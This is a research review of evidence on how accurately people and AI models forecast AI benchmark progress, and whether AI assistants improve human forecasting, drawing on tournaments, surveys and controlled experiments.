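Wu and colleagues turned published results into three types of question about the future: whether a method would achieve a certain result by a certain month, which of four technical approaches would succeed, and in which month a result would appear. An answer to the third type scored 1 for the exact month and about 10% less for each further month of error. People scored 0.65 on these questions, equivalent to being about four months off every time, and GPT-4o scored 0.54, equivalent to about six.

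Wu and colleagues do not state how many people took part. Without that number, readers can't judge how much the result depends on a few good forecasters. The participants also had help, because they received the same packets of evidence as GPT-4o.

One possible explanation for the contrast with the other two studies is that GPT-4o was out of date. Wu and colleagues also tested newer models on a much larger set of AI-related questions, though without the evidence packets. The two sets seem similarly difficult, at least on the first two question types, where GPT-4o scored 54.3% and 45.6% on the larger set.

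| Question | People | GPT-4o, same evidence | Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger set | GPT-5.4, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 73.0% | 52.5% | 60.2% | 46.4% |
| Four choices | 67.0% | 40.0% | 76.5% | 81.7% |
| Date score | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

On the four-choice questions, the choice of an old model probably explains the result, since both newer models scored higher than the people. Many of the events happened before the newer models' training data ended, so that data could have included the outcomes. This does not seem to have helped much, because across all fields of science, GPT-5.4 got 79.2% of four-choice questions right on events after that point, about 4 points less than on earlier ones.

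The model's age does not explain the yes-or-no result, because both newer models stayed well below 73%, even with evidence. When each model could search only material from before its training data ended, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 49% of yes-or-no questions about later events in all fields, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 58%.

But the yes-or-no questions are a strange test of forecasting. To create questions with the answer "no", Wu and colleagues had a language model alter a real result, often by raising its figure slightly. Their instructions give the example of changing 94.2% to 95.8%. No forecaster could be expected to know months ahead that a method would reach 94.2% but not 95.8%. Scores near 50% are therefore unsurprising on such questions, while the people's score of 73% needs an explanation.

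Hindsight may be part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues recruited people after many of the events had taken place and told them to skip anything they recognised. Someone who does not recognise a paper may still know roughly how good AI systems had become by 2025. GPT-4o received the same packets but lacked this background knowledge, because its training data ended in October 2023 and the evidence in the packets came from before that date. Hindsight would also help with dates, because someone who knows that an event has already happened will not place it in the future. GPT-4o's average forecast across all fields was February 2028, three years later than the true average. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out some familiarity with the published work among participants.

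AI systems working alone often predict dates that are too late. All six models that Wu and colleagues tested had this tendency, with median errors from four months to more than two years. For example, the models had to predict when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI agents operate a computer, would reach 83%. The best score was 79.6% in April 2026, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. A forecaster with this bias would tend to predict scores that are too low for future models.

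### What either-or answers reveal about scores

A person can have some skill at forecasting scores and still do little better than chance at picking the better of two methods when their scores are close. Suppose two methods score 60 and 63 on the same test. A forecaster who is off by 13.6 points on average, and whose errors on the two methods are independent, would rank them correctly only about 55% of the time. If the forecaster were off by 19.6 points on average, as the researchers were, the figure would be 53%.

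In practice, a forecaster's errors in predicting the two methods' scores are rarely independent. Someone who thinks a test is easier than it is will overestimate both scores, which doesn't change how they rank the methods but makes a forecast of either score wrong by the full amount of the error. The studies therefore tested different knowledge. Park and colleagues used two closely related models and varied the tests, so their forecasters mainly had to judge how hard each test was. Wen and colleagues kept the benchmarks the same within each pair and varied the method. The question about DeepSeek-Coder-V2 in Nepali requires both kinds of judgement.

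The only evidence on how accurately unaided researchers forecast scores comes from the seven people in the pilot by Park and colleagues. It suggests that researchers' forecasts could be much more accurate, and that a strong language model alone can already do somewhat better. The 22 of 45 in the study by Wen and colleagues makes it more plausible that expertise helps little in predicting results nobody has seen, but it can't be converted into an error in points. The people who outperformed GPT-4o had evidence packets and probably some hindsight, and they weren't forecasting scores, so their success doesn't show that unaided researchers forecast scores well.

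## Do AI experts predict AI performance better than other people?

AI experts have predicted recent benchmark scores somewhat better than superforecasters, but most of that evidence comes from years when nearly everyone underestimated progress. Superforecasters were more accurate when a technology did worse than expected. The main evidence comes from a 2022 tournament, a survey about 2025, a standing panel of experts, and forecasts of a trial in which novices did laboratory work with AI.

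Most of the AI questions were about the best score any system would reach by a certain date. Forecasters therefore had to judge how fast AI would improve, whereas the researchers in the smaller studies judged single results. The forecasters could also usually consult whatever they liked, so their forecasts were not strictly unaided, and the comparisons show what expertise adds when everyone can search.

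### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either superforecasters or domain experts, who worked on one of the tournament's subjects, such as AI, climate change or nuclear war. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the experts as typically working in academic departments, research labs or think tanks. Both groups could win prizes for accuracy. Participants first forecast alone, then debated with members of their own group, and finally debated in teams that mixed superforecasters and experts.

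The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* is based on the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could explain. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly at the 3rd percentile.

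The groups differed more on AI. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
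| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups thought all four outcomes unlikely, but the experts gave them about two and a half times the probability that the other group did. The outcomes all followed from the rapid improvement of language models after the tournament closed, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so anyone who expected that improvement would have done well on all four. The experts' lead is therefore weaker evidence of skill than four independent successes would be.

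The AI experts' median forecast for 2024 accuracy on MATH was about 80% (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). A similar Metaculus question resolved at 94.8% (Barnett, 2021, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?*). By that measure, the experts' forecast was about 15 points too low, although the tournament's own rules may have produced a different final score.

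The AI experts may have predicted MATH scores better partly because they had more recent news. In July 2022, Google's Minerva model raised the best score from 7% to 50%. In their first forecasts, most of which they made around that month, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024. They raised their forecasts in the later rounds. Steinhardt suggests that the AI experts may have heard about Minerva in time. A search tool could close such a gap without improving anyone's judgement.

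A few experts even had inside information. In a comment on Steinhardt's post, one participant wrote that they had skipped the question about GPT-4's MMLU result because they had known the answer many months before the public. An insider who did answer would have seemed very good at forecasting because they already knew the result.

Experts also seem to do better when they have to commit to a number. A year earlier, Steinhardt had the impression from hallway conversations that experts underestimated progress even more than other forecasters did. But in the tournament, experts gave formal forecasts and had a small financial incentive to be accurate. Steinhardt also thinks that experts who agree to register forecasts may be better at forecasting than those who don't.

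### Why the overall result was a draw

The experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. An average over all 38 questions hides this difference. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

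It is therefore hard to tell whether the AI experts understood AI better or were just optimistic and happened to be right. Questions on which AI progressed more slowly than people expected would help separate the two explanations, but AI progressed faster than expected on all four AI outcomes in the table.

The mix of questions also made it hard for any forecaster to do much better than the others. Many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. As a result, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Debate in mixed groups may have further narrowed the differences between experts and superforecasters, because they could borrow each other's arguments.

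Some participants may also have been counted in the wrong group. One participant quoted by Astral Codex Ten believed the organisers had counted them as a superforecaster when they weren't one, and said only about a third of their group joined the discussion. This is one person's account, but mislabelled or inactive participants would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups would have. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals' forecasts, while the best group was 0.18 standard deviations more accurate than the worst.

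### Mostly junior forecasters did well on 2025

People did not need long experience in AI to forecast 2025 benchmark scores well. Around the start of that year, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked 421 people to predict the best scores at the end of the year. Of these respondents, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, according to an analysis that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, wrote with AI Digest. Four-fifths of those had five years or less, so about 15% of all respondents had more.

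| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20.0 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |

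On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecasts had a mean absolute error of 10.1 percentage points, compared with 39.9 for predicting no change from the starting scores. OpenAI's o3 model raised two of the starting scores while the survey was still open, but even with the higher scores, the no-change error is about 30 points. The no-change rule that had beaten individual forecasters in the tournament therefore predicted AI benchmark scores poorly in 2025.

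These errors are for the crowd's median forecast, and a typical respondent would have been further off. The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath is partly luck. The median forecast was about 30% too low before o3's result came out and about 10% too high afterwards, so pooling early and late answers produced a figure that was almost exactly right. A study that compares experts with novices could easily mistake a difference in when people answered for a difference in skill.

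Respondents' largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and had little to do with technical knowledge. Many thought that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because such scores would attract scrutiny. Others argued only that the test was hard and did not extend the existing trend.

Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast, and these intervals were well calibrated overall. Epoch AI's figures for the five benchmarks add up to 557 of 684 intervals containing the true value, or 81%. The share ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified, but was only 58% for AI companies' revenue, which respondents underestimated by almost half. Fewer than half of respondents gave usable intervals, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. The benchmark intervals also all predicted the same five outcomes, so the results could have been quite different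 in another year.

Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected this later, and if anything slightly less accurate. This suggests that the respondents did not do well only because they expected fast progress and AI improved quickly. The survey shows that a mostly junior crowd can forecast well, but not whether its senior members did better, because Epoch AI did not compare accuracy by experience.

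### The expert panel and Todd's comparison

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, surveys experts and the public about AI roughly every month. Many of its experts do not build or study AI systems. The 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters, whose forecasting records come mostly from geopolitical questions, as the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains.

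Most of LEAP's questions are about dates still in the future, but AI has already exceeded some of the forecasts. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* asked for forecasts of the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the 2026 forecast was at least 19 percentage points too low.

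That error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader commented on the institute's post that the hard set had only 15 problems, and that the best earlier models had solved one each. The median expert in effect predicted that a model would solve two, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the length of software task that AI models would be able to complete with 80% success. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this length in hours of a human expert's time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Three days before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

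The public's median thus proved too low within weeks. How far off the other two groups were depends on the record at the end of the year. Anyone who answered in the last three days could have seen the Mythos result. Superforecasters expected models to reach eight hours earliest, in 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

That result complicates the ranking in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, reviewed forecasts of the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

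Todd's own forecasts show how large the errors could be. In 2025, Todd predicted that the best FrontierMath score would reach 32% by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score had reached 94% by September. For LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and gives the actual score as 53% by the end of 2025. The institute's figure from about the same time was 33%. On a set of 15 problems, these scores would mean eight and five problems solved, so the two figures probably refer to different models or sets of problems.

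Todd's review also covers a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They estimated when AI would solve an open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Despite their professional knowledge of AI, these researchers expected far slower progress in mathematics than AI has made.

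Some specialists instead overestimated progress. Todd considers *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI improves extremely fast, one of the most accurate forecasts, with real progress at 70–90% of its pace. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), first put the figure at about 65% in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, then raised it to about 75% in July as more data came in. Todd's range comes from a later update by the same group, so all these figures are the group's assessments of its own work.

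Todd's ranking covers only AI, so it is consistent with the tournament's overall draw between experts and superforecasters. Experts also did better than superforecasters on the tournament's four AI outcomes, but the other subjects evened out the overall result. The results also depend on the period, because when progress is faster than everyone expects, whoever forecasts the fastest progress scores best, regardless of their reasons.

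Todd's review was in October, which also makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. A forecast for the end of 2026 is certainly too low once AI passes it, while a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the year ends. This can't explain a miss of 62 points on FrontierMath, but it could make forecasters look more uniformly cautious than they were.

### When AI helped less than forecasters expected

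Forecasters made the opposite error when predicting how much AI would help people in practice. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results of a randomised trial came out. In the trial, Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025. Forecasters predicted the share of each group that would complete all three core tasks.

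| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median superforecaster's prediction for the group with AI was 11 points too high and the median virologist's was 35 points too high, with the biosecurity experts in between. The groups of forecasters were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. However, when Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time.

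The trial's result is uncertain because so few people succeeded. The percentages are consistent with five successes among 76 people without AI and four among 77 with it. The true rate for people with AI could plausibly be between about 1% and 13%, all of which is below the superforecasters' 16%.

The virologists seem to have misjudged novices more than AI. They overestimated the performance of the group without AI by 23 points. Their median forecasts for the groups with and without AI differed by 10 points, which roughly indicates how much they expected AI to help. The superforecasters' forecasts differed by a similar amount, 8 points. People who know a task well may forget how hard beginners find it, and this could also affect experts' forecasts of how well an AI system will do on tasks the experts find easy.

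Forecasters' past errors on one kind of question are a poor basis for correcting forecasts on another. A forecaster who had learned from benchmarks to expect more from AI would have been further off in this trial. The opposite lesson, to expect less from AI, doesn't hold for all of biology either, since Epoch AI mentions an earlier study in which superforecasters and biology experts greatly underestimated how much AI could help.

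Parry and colleagues did not choose any of their three groups for knowledge of AI, so the trial provides little evidence about AI experts. It does suggest that a forecasting record can matter more for accuracy than knowledge of the subject. Of the 15 most accurate respondents across 12 questions, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists.

Some people have both AI expertise and forecasting skill. Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning who also practises forecasting, predicted the best MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023 a year ahead. The results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecast ranges, so neither was a surprise. For MATH in 2024, Steinhardt's median nearly matched that of the tournament's AI experts, but Steinhardt allowed a 5% chance of a score above 97.5%, while the experts' upper limit was 95%. Steinhardt attributes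 the wider range to practice, because inexperienced forecasters usually make their ranges too narrow.

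## Does an AI assistant make human forecasters more accurate?

In the largest experiment on this question, people who consulted GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, had about a quarter less error than people who consulted a much weaker chatbot. Three other experiments found a much smaller average improvement or none. People in the four experiments forecast prices, migration, politics and whether scientific findings would hold up. None of them forecast benchmark scores, so the results apply only partly to those forecasts.

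### A careful assistant and a biased one

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) studied 991 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In November 2023, the participants forecast six quantities for the following month, such as a share index and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three chatbots, which they could consult while forecasting.

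Two of the chatbots ran on GPT-4-Turbo without internet access. The careful one was instructed to reason like a superforecaster, starting from how similar cases usually turn out and then adjusting for the details. The noisy one was instructed to be overconfident and neglect how similar cases usually turn out. The control group's chatbot ran on DaVinci-003, an older and smaller model, and was instructed not to forecast. Everyone had to exchange at least one message with their chatbot but could otherwise ignore it.

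The six quantities had different units, so Schoenegger and colleagues put the errors on a common scale. They took the distance between each forecast and the true value, trimmed the most extreme 5% at each end, and divided by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the control group's errors on that question. They then capped any remaining outliers. If the control group's errors on a benchmark question had a standard deviation of 15 points, an average error of 0.89 on this scale would be about 13 points, and 0.68 would be about 10.

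| Quantity | Control | Careful assistant | Noisy assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share index for transport companies | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants arriving by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Computing power of the Bitcoin network | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights worldwide | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted on arXiv in December | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per US dollar | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
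| All six | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Across all six questions, people with the careful assistant had 24% less error than the control group, and people with the noisy one had 28% less. The difference between the two assistants could be due to chance.

The Bitcoin question accounts for more than a third of the control group's total error. Many people seem to have confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin and entered numbers far too low. The noisy assistant's users made this mistake less often, and their median forecast was about 100,000 times higher than the others'. Without that question, the careful assistant's gain rises to 41%, which is significantly better than the noisy assistant's 29%.

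Schoenegger and colleagues decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data. Their reason is plausible, but the 24% to 28% gain comes from the analysis they had committed to in advance. Excluding one question out of six reversed the ranking of the two assistants, so a different set of questions might well have produced a different gain, however many people answered them.

Surprisingly, even the deliberately bad assistant helped. When Schoenegger and colleagues asked both assistants for direct forecasts, the noisy one was further from the truth on every question. Its forecast for the number of flights was 46% too high, yet its users had almost no error on that question. It probably helped because some people in the control group had no idea of the right order of magnitude, and a forecast that is 46% too high is still far better than one that is ten times too high. Participants could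 enter any number, and before the trimming, the groups' results on some questions differed by a factor of up to 1,000.

People forecasting benchmark scores would not get this kind of help, because they already know that the answer lies between 0 and 100, so their gain could be smaller. Of the six questions, the one about AI papers is closest in subject, and the careful assistant's users had 56% less error on it. But the answer to that question is a monthly count, which people can extrapolate from earlier months, and no such series exists for a model's performance on a test nobody has run.

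Schoenegger and colleagues also gave the control group a weak chatbot, so that people in every group would engage with the questions to a similar extent. This was sensible, but it means the experiment compared one general tool with another. The weak chatbot may have helped its users a little or misled them, so the gain over people with no chatbot could be larger or smaller than 24%. Schoenegger and colleagues think it unlikely that the assistants did more harm than good, but accept that their data can't rule it out.

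The two kinds of chatbot differed in both model strength and how readily they gave numbers, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* also notes that the mechanism behind the gain is unknown. The journal version, *AI-augmented predictions* (2025), reports the same main figures.

### Teams in Berkeley

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, ran a pilot that compared teams with and without AI. The 78 participants, students and other adults from Berkeley, California, worked in 26 teams of three. Twelve teams had no AI, and 14 each had one of four language models, ranging from a small version of Llama 3.1 to Gemini 3 Pro. The teams discussed yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet real money on events, but each person entered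 their own probability.

Ming measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), here multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores 4, and someone who always answers 50% scores 25.

| Group | People | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
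| With AI: "Automators", who adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| With AI: "Validators", who used it to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| With AI: "Cyborgs", who reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 3.8 |
| Everyone with AI | 42 | 13.6 |

The last row averages the three groups above it, weighted by size, and is the fairest comparison with people who had no AI. It shows an improvement of about 8%, but the assisted people's scores varied so much that chance could easily explain it. Most of them did better than the average person without AI, but nine did so badly that they cancelled most of the gain.

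Comparing the three styles can't show that one causes better forecasts, because Ming did not assign people to styles but sorted them afterwards by how they had worked. The Cyborgs were more curious, more willing to admit they might be wrong, and better at reasoning tests. People with those traits were more accurate even in the teams without AI, so the Cyborgs might have done well however they used the model. Members of a team also shared a discussion and a model, so the nine Cyborgs count as fewer than nine independent cases. Ming calls the comparisons descriptive and plans a larger study that assigns people to styles where possible.

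There are other reasons for caution. Ming excluded one person for a Brier score below zero. An average of squares can't be negative, which suggests an error in the data. Ming also doesn't say whether participants could look up Polymarket's own odds. Anyone who copied those odds would have scored about 3.5, close to the Cyborgs' 3.8.

In a separate group of 30 people, Ming tried a small model that asked questions but gave no answers. Those classed as Automators scored 14.9, no better than people without AI. This fits the idea that much of an assistant's benefit comes from the number it supplies, but the Automators also disliked the model intensely and may have stopped trying.

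### Showing people a statistical forecast

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a programme of the US intelligence agencies' research funder, IARPA, tested whether people and statistical models forecast better together. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports on its 2019 season, in which more than a thousand people answered 398 questions over eight months. The questions covered subjects such as exchange rates, disease outbreaks and elections.

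Benjamin and colleagues built a platform called SAGE and randomly assigned its 547 users to three groups. The first saw historical data, the second also saw a statistical model's forecast, and the third could also adjust the models. IARPA's evaluators ran a control group of 538 people from the same pool on a different platform, without charts or model forecasts. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better, adjusted for question difficulty and expressed in standard deviations from the average.

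| What people saw | Mean | Median | Cut-off for the best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charts or forecasts (other platform) | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Historical data | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Historical data and a model's forecast | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| The same, with adjustable models | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

Adding a model's forecast to the historical data improved the mean score by only 0.012 standard deviations. The control group, which had neither the data nor the forecast, had a slightly better mean score than all three SAGE groups. Its platform also differed in other ways, so the comparison within SAGE better isolates the effect of the forecast. But that comparison understates the benefit of a forecast, because the models covered only 177 of the 398 questions.

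The gain was larger for combined forecasts. SAGE's best combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.3065, on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.3398 for the control group's, a reduction of about 10%. But the SAGE forecast also included the control group's forecasts, so it drew on about twice as many people. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that 31% of the improvement came from a better averaging formula, 66% from applying that formula to everyone's forecasts, and 3% from adding the models' own forecasts. The models may have contributed more than 3%, because some of the extra people had seen a model's forecast, but most of the 10% reduction does not show how much assistance helps an individual.

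One reason for the small effect on individuals is that people largely ignored the models. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, studied the same platform and treated each forecast as a mixture:

forecast = α × own view + (1 − α) × model's forecast

The researchers couldn't observe what people would have answered without the model, so they estimated it from a group that hadn't seen a model's forecast. On average, people gave their own forecast a weight (α) of 0.86 and the model's only 0.14. So someone who expected a score of 60 and saw a tool's forecast of 20 would answer about 54. If 20 were correct, their error would fall only from 40 points to about 34.

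A chatbot's forecast, presented with supporting arguments, may be more persuasive than a line on a chart. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, participants listed the specialised tool's output among their methods for two thirds of their answers. Training may also help. Benjamin and colleagues gave a random half of their users about 30 minutes of instruction, partly on how to balance a model's forecast against their own knowledge. Those users were then more accurate than the rest by 0.56 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Researchers who include such a lesson when testing a forecasting tool would need to give it to all participants, or they could mistake the lesson's effect for the tool's.

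### Predicting whether findings replicate

In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) asked 97 social science researchers whether published findings would replicate, meaning that a new study would find the same result. This is the closest task to forecasting an unpublished benchmark score, because in both cases the answer depends on the details of a study and forecasters can't look it up.

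The researchers traded contracts that paid out if a finding replicated, so a price of 70 cents represented a 70% chance. In the mixed markets, they traded alongside automated agents. Chakravorti and colleagues had trained these agents, which were not language models, on 402 earlier replications, using 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics and where it was published. The markets ran in April 2023. Three fields, with five findings each, also had markets without agents. The table gives the MAE of the final prices. Pricing every contract at 50 cents would give an MAE of 0.5.

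| Field | People only | People and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.414 | 0.411 |
| Sociology | 0.536 | 0.424 |
| Psychology | 0.378 | 0.523 |
| Average | 0.443 | 0.453 |

The agents made almost no difference on average. If a price above 50 cents counts as a "yes", people alone were right about nine of the 15 findings, and people with agents were right about seven. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that markets combining people and agents consistently matched or outperformed people alone and agents alone, but the psychology results contradict this.

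The agents added little useful information. In agent-only markets, they gave each of the 30 findings a 61% to 76% chance of replicating, although only 17 did. They also had far more money to trade with than the people did, which may explain why they moved prices so far in the mixed markets. For one psychology finding that failed to replicate, the price was 17 cents when people traded alone and 57 cents in the mixed market. The agents' influence helped with a sociology finding that did replicate. Its price was 23 cents when people traded alone and 77 cents in the mixed market.

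An assistant that gives nearly the same forecast for everything is like always guessing the average. It can help people avoid extreme errors, but it can't help them identify unusual cases. In the pilot by Park and colleagues, researchers had the most trouble telling hard tests from easy ones, and a tool like these agents would not help them with that.

### Does shared advice spoil the average?

Combining forecasts usually improves accuracy because people's errors partly cancel. If everyone consults the same assistant, they may all make the same error, which averaging can't remove. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* notes that a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add more to a combined forecast than a stronger one who makes the same errors as the others.

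Schoenegger and colleagues tested this by comparing the groups' medians on each question. Across all six questions, the median's average error was 0.55 in the control group, 0.52 with the careful assistant and 0.41 with the noisy one, so neither assistant made the median less accurate. Without the Bitcoin question, the errors were 0.15, 0.11 and 0.28. The noisy assistant then made the median much less accurate, even though it still made individuals more accurate. This could have happened because its biased advice prevented wild guesses but pushed everyone in the same direction. However, this result rests on only five questions, chosen after the fact, so it suggests a possible risk but doesn't establish one. Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that their data show no consistent harm.

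Good advice can apparently make people's forecasts more similar without making their average less accurate. Abeliuk and colleagues found that the variance of people's forecasts was 29% lower when they saw a statistical model's forecast. Benjamin and colleagues found that people's combined forecasts had Brier scores about 6% better when they had seen such a forecast than when they had not, though chance could explain the improvement.

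### Do weaker forecasters gain more?

Schoenegger and colleagues found that an AI assistant helped stronger and weaker forecasters by almost exactly the same amount. They had expected it to help the weakest most, as experiments have found in several other kinds of work, including customer support and programming. They measured skill with a few short questions, such as the probability of an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more within six weeks, and compared the better half of participants with the rest.

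This is weaker evidence of equal gains than it seems. The short test may hardly have measured skill, because in the control group the "higher-skill" half had only 0.06 less error than the other half on the main questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The two halves' gains from the careful assistant could also plausibly have differed by up to 0.12 in either direction, which is more than half the average gain of 0.21.

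Benjamin and colleagues concluded instead that statistical forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. On questions with data charts, skilled forecasters who saw a model's forecast scored −0.618, compared with −0.545 for the control group. However, these figures seem to describe the best quarter of scores on the same questions, and a group with more varied scores will have a better top quarter even if skill makes no difference. Abeliuk and colleagues used a sounder method, measuring skill on 126 separate questions, and found that only the best forecasters relied on the models when the models were likely to be right.

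Ming's results can support either view. Among people without AI, those with higher scores on reasoning tests were clearly more accurate. This relation almost disappeared among people with AI, as it would if the model had helped weaker reasoners most. But the few people who did best with AI were also better reasoners than the other users, and the nine Validators' very poor scores could have hidden a relation in the rest of the group.

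These findings are less contradictory than they look, because weaker and stronger forecasters each have an advantage when using an assistant. Weaker forecasters gain more from the same reliance on a good assistant because their own forecasts are further off. Stronger forecasters are better at telling when the assistant is wrong, so they lose less to its mistakes. That skill would matter a good deal with Mittal and colleagues' tool, which occasionally misses by a lot.

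None of these studies shows whether an AI assistant improves accuracy more for novices in a subject than for experts. Schoenegger and colleagues, Benjamin and colleagues, and Ming compared people by forecasting skill or personal traits, and everyone in the replication markets was a PhD student or had a similar or higher academic qualification. Mittal and colleagues recruited both novices and experts in AI, but reported their ratings rather than their errors.

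### How much could score forecasts improve?

The gain of 24% to 28% is the best available estimate for people who switch from a weak chatbot to a strong one when forecasting open-ended quantities. If the seven researchers in the pilot by Park and colleagues gained as much, their mean absolute error would fall from 19.6 to about 15 points. An 8% gain, like the uncertain one in Berkeley, would lower it only to 18.

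A rough calculation suggests that the gain from a tool depends heavily on how willing people are to follow its advice. If someone gives a tool the same weight on every question, their MAE can't be higher than the weighted average of their own MAE and the tool's. GPT-5's MAE on the researchers' questions was 13.6. If the researchers gave it a weight of 14%, as on the SAGE platform, their MAE would be at most 18.8, so the guaranteed part of the gain is less than a point. With equal weights, their MAE would be at most 16.6. The gains could be larger in both cases, because a person's errors and a tool's sometimes cancel.

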